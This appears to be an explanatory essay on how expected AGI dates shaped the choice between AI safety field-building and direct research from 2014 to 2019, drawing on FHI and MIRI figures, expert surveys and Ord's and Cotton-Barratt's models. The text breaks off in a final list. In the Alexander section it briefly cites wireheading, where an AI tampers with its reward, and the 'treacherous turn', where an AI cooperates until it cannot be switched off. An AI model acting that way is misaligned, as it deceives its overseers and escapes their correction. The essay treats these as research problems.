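# Field-building or direct research: how expected AGI dates shaped AI safety priorities, 2014 to 2019

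## Field-building, direct research and the state of AI safety in 2014

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across roughly all intellectual tasks. AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from such systems, including the risk that people build a machine far more capable than themselves and cannot control what it pursues. In 2014 AGI did not exist, and very few people worked on making it safe. Someone who wanted to help could spend the next year on direct research or on field-building. Direct research, also called object-level research, is work on the technical problem itself. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill, funding or standing of the people who do AI safety.

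A donor faced the same choice in money, and for one institute we know roughly what each option cost. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. In April 2014 one of its research fellows, Nick Beckstead, asked its academic manager what the institute would do with more funding. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, put the cost of a researcher for a year at about £55,000 for salary and bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of administration. A typical researcher-year yielded about four published papers. For around £60,000 FHI might instead have run thesis prizes, held a summer school for very talented young people or given away important books. It had already tried a couple of prizes of a few thousand pounds each and thought them a cheap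 way to get to know promising researchers. (Beckstead was asking about his own employer, and he warned readers of the bias.)

Whether field-building or direct research does more good depends partly on when AGI arrives. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over that date. Someone with short timelines thinks AGI will probably arrive within the next few years, while someone with long timelines thinks it is probably decades away. Writers differ on which event they are predicting. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses timelines to mean the time until AI has transformative effects on the world, which might come before any system matches humans at everything.

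Field-building covers more than recruitment. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) includes in it persuading other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, developing research agendas, setting up organisations and helping to direct funding. It is hard to show that progress is possible without making some, so field-building overlaps with direct research.

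The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that does mathematical research on AI safety, did both direct research and field-building in 2014. Its paper on problems of self-reference in self-improving AI was direct research. Its sponsorship of SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented high-school students, was very long-term field-building, since the camp did not teach MIRI's research. The overview of its technical agenda was both, since MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists it among the year's 14 technical papers and reports and also among MIRI's efforts to draw in newcomers.

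Research can also help build the field even when it solves very little. MIRI (2013) observed that mathematical research gets academic attention more easily than strategic research on AI risk, which tends to be speculative and to rest on assumptions that other researchers may not share. A theorem of modest use for safety might therefore interest a mathematician who would not read an essay about superintelligence. In a 2014 essay, Ord, who worked at FHI, generally favoured growing the field first, but he allowed that some early research might be worth doing because it would give the subject enough credibility to attract mainstream academics.

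### Who was working on it

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*. It began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, hired two more in April and reached four in March 2015. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014. MIRI said it had identified open problems but had very few researchers available to work on them.

Even after MIRI found mathematicians, people new to the subject struggled to contribute at its research workshops. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) attributes this to their needing better tutorials and more time with the problems first. MIRI also distinguished recruiting its own researchers from creating a wider field, two aims that field-building usually combines. Most of its planned activities would serve both, but it would put recruitment first where they conflicted sharply. It argued that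 this research is best done as a full-time career and that only MIRI offered such jobs. The claim about jobs holds, at best, for MIRI's own research programme, because FHI had hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers, as Sandberg records.

FHI was the larger institute, with an annual budget of about £700,000 and 12 staff, nine of them researchers. AI was only one of its subjects. More than 80% of its money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, and these funders constrained what most of the staff could study. Only Bostrom and Dewey could give nearly all their time to what they thought most important. Unlike MIRI, FHI was short of money rather than people. About eighteen months earlier, it had found four highly qualified applicants for a post but could afford only one. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that a shortage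 of talent would begin to limit FHI if a large sum, such as £2 million, arrived at short notice, and that a more systematic search would easily overcome it.

The other two organisations had barely started. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had three co-founders, the philosopher Huw Price, the donor Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, all of whom had other full-time jobs. Tallinn had given £60,000 to start it, and it had since received another £24,000. Another donor had promised £50,000 a year for three years, which left CSER £20,000 a year short of the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. It held workshops and advised policymakers, but its research programmes had not begun. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark led in Boston, started in 2014 and relied on volunteers. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*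 (2015), a review of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives no budget figure for either CSER or FLI.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending across the field in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. This is less than the two institutes' combined income, partly because the estimate includes only the share of a mixed institute's work that concerned AI. That share was a judgement based on the institute's projects, so the total is accurate to roughly the nearest half-million dollars at best. A headcount is even less precise. MIRI had three technical researchers by the end of the year and FHI had nine researchers, about a dozen salaried people in all, but several of them spent much of their time on other subjects. For comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, though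 it includes policy and advocacy work.

Hardly any of the dozen came from mainstream machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data and which had produced most of the field's recent progress. GiveWell found in August 2015 that dedicated researchers gave these risks very little attention, and that very little of that attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. MIRI's agenda relied on formal logic and philosophy. AI Impacts notes that the agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning, the neural-network methods that were then becoming dominant in AI.

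Some of this absence comes from how people defined the field. The spending estimate leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification or control for ordinary engineering reasons. Some of their results may well have mattered for AGI, but they were not working on AGI risk, so a donor who wanted people to work on it could not simply count them. Still, by June 2014 MIRI had heard that AI researchers who had talked with the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and others were asking what the technical agenda was and what their students could do.

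### When experts expected AGI

Most of the dates that people cited in 2014 came from one survey. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a questionnaire they sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided the term AGI, which they thought would associate the survey with a particular camp, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant AI that could do the work of most professions no worse than an ordinary person does it. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a system, assuming no major disruption held science back. They could also tick "never".

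The first group (PT-AI) had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and leaned towards theory and scepticism. The second (AGI) had attended two 2012 conferences on general AI and mostly believed in building it. The third (EETN) belonged to the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The fourth (TOP100) were the hundred most cited living authors in the field. The years given for each group's forecasts are medians.

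| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The headline year of 2040 deserves less trust than it got. It matches the answer of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the responses and had an obvious stake in general AI, while each of the other groups gave 2048 or 2050. About two thirds of all responses came from people who had attended conferences that the surveyors themselves had organised or hosted. The TOP100 figure of 2050 looks like the more neutral one, but it rests on 29 people. (It also circulates in two versions: AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2040 for this group,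 citing Bostrom's book, where the survey paper has 2050.)

The survey may also have missed sceptics who chose not to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and others who found the idea confused may have declined without saying so. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 non-respondents to reply. The three answers they received did not tend towards later dates, but three are too few to settle much. The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so for the 50% question, too few to shift the median far, but 28 did for the 90% question, and counting them would push its median of 2075 later.

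Wording and audience also seem to matter a lot. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said never. The question set a harder test than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and it was put to a different group, but the gap between the two results is very large. Müller and Bostrom also knew that AI predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and 2040 was 27 years away. They said they aimed to gauge perception and did not claim to have well-founded forecasts.

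Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely in 2026. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) was 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100.

### Why the date matters

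Field-building is slow to produce research. The payoff lag, the time between the effort and the first research it produces, might easily be a decade for a high-school student. In early 2015, MIRI could report that at least one SPARC graduate had expressed serious interest in working there, but most were still too early in their studies for that.

An example with invented numbers shows how this lag affects the value of outreach. Suppose that a year of outreach in 2014 interests one able student, who has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a safety researcher after six years of training. If AGI arrives in 2022, the survey's 10% year, the student has at most two years to contribute, so the outreach produces at most a fifth of a researcher-year on average. If AGI arrives in 2040, it produces two researcher-years, and if in 2050, three. A year of direct research in 2014 produces one researcher-year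 in all three cases, which is far more than outreach if AGI arrives in 2022 but less if it arrives in 2040 or 2050. This calculation treats all research years as equally useful, which they surely are not, and ignores any further people the student might bring in.

The calculation also treats the arrival of AGI as a hard deadline, because the main worry concerns the first very capable systems. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and if people lose control at that point, a safety method finished a year later is useless. But the deadline may be softer. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey saw only a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance within thirty years. If the gap is long and the early systems are manageable,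 research could remain useful well after AGI arrives, and people who joined the field late would contribute more than the calculation implies.

A distant AGI date also weakens the case for direct research. GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and saw a substantial chance that other people would do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. It still saw a case for starting, because many of the surveyed experts had put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence within ten years, and a mature research effort might take a long time to grow. Ord took the survey's two medians to mean that most of the risk from AI was some 25 to 35 years away, which he thought was long enough to put growth first.

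## The 2014 argument for growing the field first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay dated 3 July 2014, Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good if the danger is decades away. The essay covered all risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, but AI was his main example. He found one reason to delay work and four reasons to do certain kinds of work early.

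The reason for delay is what Ord called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing which work will matter for a distant risk. He imagined someone who thinks AI is the largest risk and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the largest risk, or that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical work. If she had waited, she would have known more about what was needed, and other people might have built tools that made the work easier.

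Course-setting, or finding and correcting the direction of a long effort, is more valuable early on. Ord's example was a movement that builds up specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. The sooner it notices, the fewer careers it misdirects. Self-improvement is also more valuable early on, because someone who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than someone who takes one at 50. Ord counted only improvements that last and need little upkeep, including improvements to organisations, such as making one less likely to collapse.

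Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, so it would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thought movement-building could grow at double-digit rates for a while, since new members put some of their effort into recruiting others.

The last consideration is serial depth, the number of research steps that must be done one after another, no matter how many people are working. If safety research needs a long chain of discoveries, someone has to start early. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of the other four.

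### From five considerations to a schedule

If nobody can see the danger clearly yet, it makes sense to build up resources that will be useful whatever it turns out to be. Money, political influence and committed supporters can be redirected to a different problem later, but a theorem about one AI design mostly can't. Ord therefore wanted more course-setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. The best career advice might change in the same way, from movement-building or course-setting, to accumulating flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. On this schedule, the shift to research would begin in about 2024.

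MIRI had already been through something like the first stage. MIRI (2024) says its main aim from about 2006 to 2012 was to establish communities and fields of inquiry concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving. In 2013 it turned to mathematical research and to helping the wider alignment field start well. So MIRI was shifting towards research just as Ord advised the movement as a whole to put growth first. MIRI's shift is compatible with Ord's advice if MIRI was the exception that kept some research going, but Ord did not say how large such an exception should be.

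The argument depends mostly on four numbers. Ord took the first, 25 to 35 years until most of the risk from AI, from the survey of experts' opinions. The other three are his own judgements, which he did not measure or derive. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also thought it quite plausible that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. And he said an extra early hour of movement-building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. He suggested that quantitative models might improve on his account.

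Ord did not say what his second factor of ten was relative to. Multiplying the two factors to conclude that growth was a hundred times better than research in 2014 works only if he meant both as comparisons with an hour of later research.

The hundred hours are easier to check. For one hour to become a hundred through compounding alone, the movement would have to grow by about 20% a year for 25 years, or 14% a year for 35. Both rates fit Ord's "double digit" growth, but the movement would have to sustain them throughout. Outreach could also return a hundred to one without compounding, if 20 hours of conversation persuaded one person to spend a single working year, or about 2,000 hours, on the problem. This seems believable for the best conversations in 2014, when few people had heard the argument. It is much less clear that the average hour of outreach did as well, since most conversations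 persuade nobody and new researchers need years of training.

### How much is early research worth?

One way to judge the factor of a tenth is to break it into separate probabilities. Suppose an early researcher has an even chance of each of four things: she has picked the right risk, she has picked the right part of it, nobody else would have done the work, and later tools will not make it trivial. If these are independent and any one failure makes the work worthless, it keeps a sixteenth of its expected value. A mathematician who is already sure that AI is the largest risk and that nobody else will do the work faces only the other two uncertainties, so her work keeps a quarter.

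The odds are invented, but Ord's figure seems reasonable for someone unsure about everything and too pessimistic for someone with settled views on the first and third questions. MIRI's staff mostly had such views. Whether those views were justified is a separate dispute that changing the expected date of AGI would not resolve.

Some people discounted early research far more heavily than Ord did. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29*, the last post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research. Ng compared preventing evil AI to preventing overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which he did not know how to work on productively now. One member of the group found this somewhat reasonable for technical work, but argued that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious when it came, whereas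 people may not notice when safety research becomes possible, and that point may come too late.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to a similar objection in 2015, in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, on Slate Star Codex. In an earlier discussion on the blog, the worry had been that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. Alexander's answer was that some problems affect broad classes of minds, so researchers can study them before they know what the first AGI will look like. He gave three examples:

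- A system that learns from rewards may find that the easiest way to get them is to tamper with its own reward signal, which people in the field call wireheading.
- A system that weighs payoffs by their probabilities may give in to an absurd threat, if the threatened punishment is large enough to outweigh its tiny likelihood.
- A system that follows an order literally may do something terrible that the person giving the order never intended.

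Alexander thought future AIs would almost certainly use reinforcement learning, formal mathematical decision-making, or both. He wanted people to understand the general problems by the time engineers had to deal with them, but he did not expect anyone in 2015 to write a conscience for an AI of 2075.

He also questioned whether researchers will understand the problem better as AGI gets closer. Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while humans can still switch it off and changes its behaviour once they cannot. If that can happen, researchers who wait for better evidence could draw false confidence from experiments on weaker systems. And if AI passes from human level to far beyond it within days or months, researchers will have too little time to benefit from studying it up close. Both points weaken nearsightedness as a reason for delay, but only for failures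 that weaker systems do not show. Having the actual system to study should help a great deal with other failures.

Alexander's essay challenges Ord's argument less than it first seems to. Alexander put only about 50% on the claim that useful research was possible in 2015, and another 50% or so on the claim that people should therefore start. He was arguing against people who would do nothing yet, and he compared the money spent on AI risk with the far larger sum that one boxer had earned from a single fight. Ord wanted people to spend their time recruiting others, and Alexander's comparison does not show that early research is more useful than recruitment. Alexander thought the field most lacked intelligent people in philosophy, AI, mathematics and neuroscience who would work on these problems and encourage their colleagues to take them seriously, so he was asking for recruitment as well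 as research.

### Plateaus and dilution

Ord expected fast growth to last only until the movement had reached the people who were easiest to reach or most naturally interested. He suggested that if the movement then spends a long time at a plateau, growth should be treated as a form of self-improvement, like a change that lets an organisation raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000.

With this caveat, the return is much smaller than a hundred hours. If growth of 20% a year stops after ten years, one hour turns into about six. The caveat also limits how much a distant AGI date helps the case for growth. If the field will level off at 1,000 researchers and an early push gets it there a year sooner, the push adds roughly 1,000 researcher-years, whether AGI arrives five years after the plateau or thirty. The extra decades increase the benefit only if the push also raises the level at which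 the field settles.

He also thought that a movement could grow too quickly. Newcomers might add more noise than signal, change the movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. By 2015, people in AI safety had specific versions of this worry. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grantmaker, interviewed Bostrom in May of that year and reported that he wanted new AI researchers to learn the existing safety literature and develop ideas from it. He thought this more useful than having established researchers rebrand their long-standing work as AI safety, which would increase the headcount without adding any research. MIRI's 2015 post *Why Now Matters* describes a related fear, that the new interest in AI risk might all go into short-term projects, such as safer drones and driverless cars, and produce no progress on the long-term problem. MIRI was raising money to prevent this, so it had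 a reason to stress the danger. Alexander doubted that public attention helped at all, since he thought the median viewer of a film about killer robots was probably doing more harm than good.

A field that guards against dilution will probably grow more slowly. If caution limits growth to 10% a year, an hour invested early becomes about eleven hours after 25 years. Guarding against dilution also requires people who can tell good safety research from bad, which they mostly learn by doing safety research. Bostrom wrote in *The Road Ahead*, a set of conference slides, that the field needs, among other things, to be orderly enough for people to judge merit.

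Ord's case for growth relies on resources that can move to whatever turns out to matter, but recruits are also less flexible than money. Someone who has spent six years learning mathematical logic for one research agenda cannot switch as easily as a donor can redirect a grant. Recruiting specialists therefore brings back some of the nearsightedness that growth was supposed to avoid. Recruiting generalists brings back less of it, but they need further training before they can do research.

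### Research as a way of growing

Ord's last caveat was that some specialist research might have to come early, both to win over mainstream academics and to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. He added that a movement that stayed abstract for too long would find it extremely difficult to keep its supporters. He thought his overall picture still held, since in each case the early research is valuable for helping with course-setting, self-improvement or growth.

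That defence makes Ord's advice less specific, because if research counts as growth whenever it attracts people, nearly everything MIRI did in 2014 and 2015 fits the advice. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes six workshops that MIRI set up that summer to introduce newcomers to open problems in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. MIRI could run them only because its researchers had already found these problems and made enough progress to explain them.

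The distinction still matters because the two motives lead to different projects. Someone who wants to attract mathematicians should pick an elegant problem that they can publish on, while someone who wants AGI to be safe should pick whichever problem is blocking progress on the others, even if it is ugly and no journal will take it. The first person might also stop after a few good papers, since those might be enough to make the subject credible, but the second would have to continue until the problem was solved.

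Ord's contrast is most convincing as advice about how to spend an additional hour once a field already has enough research to show people. AI safety, with about a dozen salaried people, had probably not reached that point in 2014. Given Ord's own caveats, AI safety researchers at the time had little reason to stop doing research.

MIRI's 2015 fundraising post mixed the motives, using a case for what Ord called growth and course-setting to raise money for a research institute. MIRI said it would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years, which implies a discount rate of about 15% a year. It expected large funders to enter the field within those five years, making money easier to find later. It also argued that growth in 2015 was much more valuable than later growth, because there was little consensus on how to approach the problem and researchers already in the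 field could help set its direction. This argument depends on the field being young rather than on AGI arriving soon.

### The reply from serial depth

A stronger objection to growing first is that some research cannot be hurried later, even by a much larger field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the underlying claim in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), a year before Ord's essay. He thought research leading to unfriendly AI probably needed fewer steps done in sequence and was easier to divide among many people than research on friendly AI (FAI), which would have goals that are good for humans. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to him, explains his reasoning that safety research probably depends more on insights that build on one another.

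Yudkowsky used this to suggest that slower economic growth might be good, since it would give safety researchers more time. The same point also matters for Ord's schedule, because if each insight depends on the one before, a thousand researchers who arrive in 2035 cannot make up for twenty years in which nobody took the early steps.

How early safety work must start depends on how long its chain of successive discoveries takes. If safety needs ten discoveries and each takes three years however many people help, the chain takes 30 years, and work should have begun in 2010 for AGI in 2040. If it needs four discoveries of two years each, work could start in 2032. Nobody in 2014 knew which of these was closer to the truth. Ord observed that examples from the business literature had a timescale of a couple of years at most, and he was not sure that the benefit of an earlier start outweighed the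 risk of working on the wrong problem. His examples are not very reassuring, though, because a company that adds staff to a late project usually knows what it is trying to build, and safety researchers in 2014 did not.

Alexander offered a much longer timescale. He saw Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else, as one of a family of problems that an AI's decision-making might have to handle. People had thought about it for 345 years without finding a fully general solution, and the survey's median date left 25 years. But for most of that time hardly anyone worked on the question in a form that would help to design a machine, so the 345 years are weak evidence of how many steps a solution needs. His comparison with the 1956 Dartmouth conference seems fairer. The researchers there gave themselves two months to teach computers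 to understand human language, which suggests that experts can badly underestimate how long a new kind of problem will take.

MIRI's description of its own work fits the serial view. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that its foundational research was meant to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment" and "AGI", so that later developers could see the problem properly. It cites a story by Yudkowsky in which people try to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Hiring more rocket engineers would not help them much until somebody had worked out the mechanics. MIRI also said that it had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual type of mathematician, but it believed that its newer research could use excellent engineers from many backgrounds.

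The change suggests that serial depth depends partly on the research programme and not only on the problem of AI safety. Paul Christiano, whose approach to safety Bostrom's slides list separately from MIRI's, seems to have disagreed with Yudkowsky altogether. A reply to the online forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* points to an interview in which he appears to reject the claim. A more general reason for doubt is that if a small group could solve the problem over several decades, a large part of the AI community might solve it in a fraction of that time, and would be more likely to try once AGI looked close. But this assumes that the work can be divided well among many people, which is the point in dispute.

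Even if the chain is long, it needs an early start but not necessarily a large early workforce. A few people could work on the first steps while everyone else recruited, which would require only a small exception to Ord's schedule. That would be an easy compromise in a field of a thousand, but in 2014 little more than a few people were doing technical safety research, so the exception would have taken up most of the available research time. Donors, organisers and others who were not going to do the research themselves would then have had to grow the field.

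### Bostrom on building capacity

Bostrom reached a similar ordering in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. As Grace summarises it, he began with the point that solving a problem in mathematics or philosophy usually brings forward an answer that somebody would have found later. For many questions the delay does no harm, but it matters a lot for AI safety, where an answer is useful only if it comes in time. He wanted people to choose work that would be good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and that would achieve a lot for the effort.

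Two kinds of work seemed to him to pass these tests. The first was strategic analysis, especially the search for what he called crucial considerations, ideas that could reverse a judgement about whether an action helps or harms. The second was capacity-building, which meant assembling a capable base of supporters who take the future seriously and can respond to new information, for example an informed and discerning network of donors. He also cared about the growing field's culture, and about whether its members would share information and change course when they should. He listed technical safety research after these, among further measures that might be cost-effective.

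Strategic analysis is close to Ord's course-setting, and capacity-building covers much of what Ord called growth and self-improvement, but Bostrom's reasons were different. He worried that people did not know which actions would turn out to be harmful. His remedies in *Crucial considerations and wise philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), a talk he gave six days after the date on Ord's essay, included building civilisation's capacity for wise deliberation. This uncertainty would be a problem whether AGI was 15 or 50 years away. A short deadline would leave less time to use the capacity, but Bostrom's case does not depend on a long period of compounding growth.

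Bostrom's advice was also harder to act on than Ord's. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a largely admiring review, Brundage found the final chapters of Bostrom's book fairly abstract and short of concrete suggestions. Bostrom was more specific in the later slides, where he listed both theoretical progress on the control problem (how to keep a superintelligent AI from acting against its makers' wishes) and creating "hirable safety experts". He also listed the research infrastructure he thought the field needed over the following two years, including the existing institutes, possible new centres at universities such as Berkeley and MIT, and talent scouting. He seems to have expected the research and the institutions to develop together, without a decade set aside for growth.

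Ord's schedule depends much more on the date. It uses the survey's medians, but a median of 2040 means about a 50% chance of AGI before then. The experts gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2022, two years before Ord's decade of growth would have ended. Ord later added a note to the essay about a major reason for early research that he had missed and Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. It is based on this same uncertainty about when the risk will come.

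## The 2015 models comparing early and late AI

If AGI arrives in fifty years, many later researchers will be able to prepare for it, but if it arrives in ten, only people who are already working can. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two mathematical models around this point, which Ord said he had missed. Cotton-Barratt worked with Ord at FHI and accepted much of Ord's case for growing the field first.

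His argument begins with diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, an extra hour of work tends to add less to the chance of solving it if the total number of hours will be large. If AGI comes early, a small field will have had only a few years to work on safety, whereas if it comes late, a richer world will have had decades and the total may be many times larger. So an hour spent preparing for early AGI helps more if AGI comes early than an hour spent preparing for late AGI helps if it comes late. He concluded that people should work on early scenarios more than their likelihood and impact alone would justify.

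This favours direct research, because outreach that takes decades to produce results would not help anyone who has to deal with AGI in 2025. Cotton-Barratt also gave a simpler reason not to wait, which is that a catastrophe or another unforeseen event might ruin long preparations before they produced results. He did not think these reasons settled the matter, since an hour of outreach could still do more good than an hour of direct research if it led to enough research later.

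He called AGI "soon" if it came within two decades, by about 2035, and "later" if it came in the five decades after that. He left out timelines longer than 70 years because work done in 2015 would probably matter less in them. He set the cutoff at 20 years because his impression was that the best strategies diverge around that point, but readers could move it without changing the structure of the models.

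To prepare for early AGI, he suggested looking for solutions to the value-loading problem, which is how to give an AI the values its makers want. Researchers might also have to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem only for that kind. In an online discussion, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he also suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AGI, working out how to contain an AI, and collecting good data on human values in case machines can learn them easily. He thought all of these might turn out to be useless but could still be worth trying.

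### Why extra work is worth less as the total grows

The models need a rule for how fast returns diminish, and the rule comes from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem has a difficulty D, so that D units of work solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing. Someone who does not know D even to the nearest factor of ten might spread their probability evenly across orders of magnitude. They would then think D as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that z units of work are enough is

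P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Every doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, which is what logarithmic returns means. The gain from one more unit of work is the derivative:

dP/dz = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

The gain is therefore proportional to 1/z. For example, if the difficulty lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, each doubling of the total adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds about 0.011 points when the total is 1,000 and about 0.0011 points when it is 10,000.

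Here z must be all the work anyone will have done by the time people need the solution, including future work. An extra researcher-year in 2015 changes the outcome only if the field would otherwise have fallen just short when AGI arrived. Future researchers' work therefore makes present work on late AGI less valuable.

### The direct-value model and the growth model

In the direct-value model, extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt wrote S for the problem of making AGI safe if it comes soon and L for the same problem if it comes later. The value v of one more unit of work on either problem X is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it:

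v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Under logarithmic returns, m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The symbols mean the following:

- p(S) and p(L) are the probabilities that people first have to deal with roughly human-level AGI in the early or the late period.
- n(S) and n(L) measure how relevant present work is to each problem, compared with work done when AGI is nearly here. They turn Ord's nearsightedness into a number.
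- r(S) and r(L) are the total amounts of relevant work, past and future, that each problem will receive before AGI arrives, if it is the problem that people actually face.

The last ratio has the late total on top because a larger total makes each extra unit less valuable. A result above 1 favours work on early AGI.

The full version in the appendix has another factor for how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt dropped it because it rarely changes much. Even if one problem's difficulty might span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the factor would be 2.

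He also noted that r is uncertain, and that the right quantity to use is therefore the average of 1/r, which gives small totals a lot of weight. If late AGI is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, an extra researcher-year is worth about as much as if the total were certain to be 2,000.

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work today brings in more work later. Total work on each problem grows exponentially until AGI arrives, so anyone who raises the total by 1% now leaves it 1% higher from then on. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 100,000. The date of AGI therefore drops out, apart from its effect on the probabilities. What matters is how large a share one unit adds to the work already done, which is 1/h(X) if h(X) is all past work on the problem:

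v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The nearsightedness ratio is missing here, presumably because later people do most of the research and can see the problem more clearly.

### What FHI researchers estimated

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at FHI to estimate the four ratios. Eight estimated the probability ratio after discussing it, and five estimated each of the other three without discussion.

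| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), likelihood | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L), relevance of present work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| r(L)/r(S), total work | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| h(L)/h(S), past work | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the median values, extra research on early AGI is about 3.3 times as valuable as extra research on late AGI in the direct-value model (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). In the growth model, the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra research on late AGI is about one and a half times as valuable.

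The estimates vary enough to support almost any answer. Multiplying the lowest figures together gives about 0.12 in the direct-value model, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The growth model runs from 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no single researcher held either extreme combination, and the probability ratio of 1.7 may be one person's unusual view, since at least four of the eight ratios lay between 0.17 and 0.22. If the probability ratio stays at 0.22, 19 of the 25 ways to pair the other two estimates favour early work in the direct-value model. In the growth model, two of the five estimates of past work favour it. So the direct-value model leans fairly consistently towards early AGI, while the growth model could easily go either way.

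The probability ratio is less certain than the narrow cluster of estimates suggests. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of early AGI, given that AGI comes within 70 years. The experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected AGI sooner. Drawing straight lines between the medians for the hundred most cited authors gives about a 27% chance by 2035, and doing the same for all respondents gives about 39%. These figures raise the growth model's result from 0.66 to about 1.2 or 2, so it also favours work on early AGI. FHI's researchers may have had good reasons to be more sceptical of early AGI than the survey respondents, but the growth model favours work on late AGI only if they were right.

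The relevance ratio is lower than readers of Ord's essay might expect. If present research on late AGI keeps only a tenth of its value, as he thought plausible, a ratio of 1.5 means that research on early AGI keeps only 15% of its value. Both kinds of research would then be poorly aimed, and the case for research on early AGI would rest mostly on how little of it will be done.

### What the models imply for field-building

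Cotton-Barratt drew four conclusions, all of them cautious:

- Work on early and late AGI is of broadly similar value, since neither beats the other by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.
- Work on late AGI is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and people should design it largely for that purpose.
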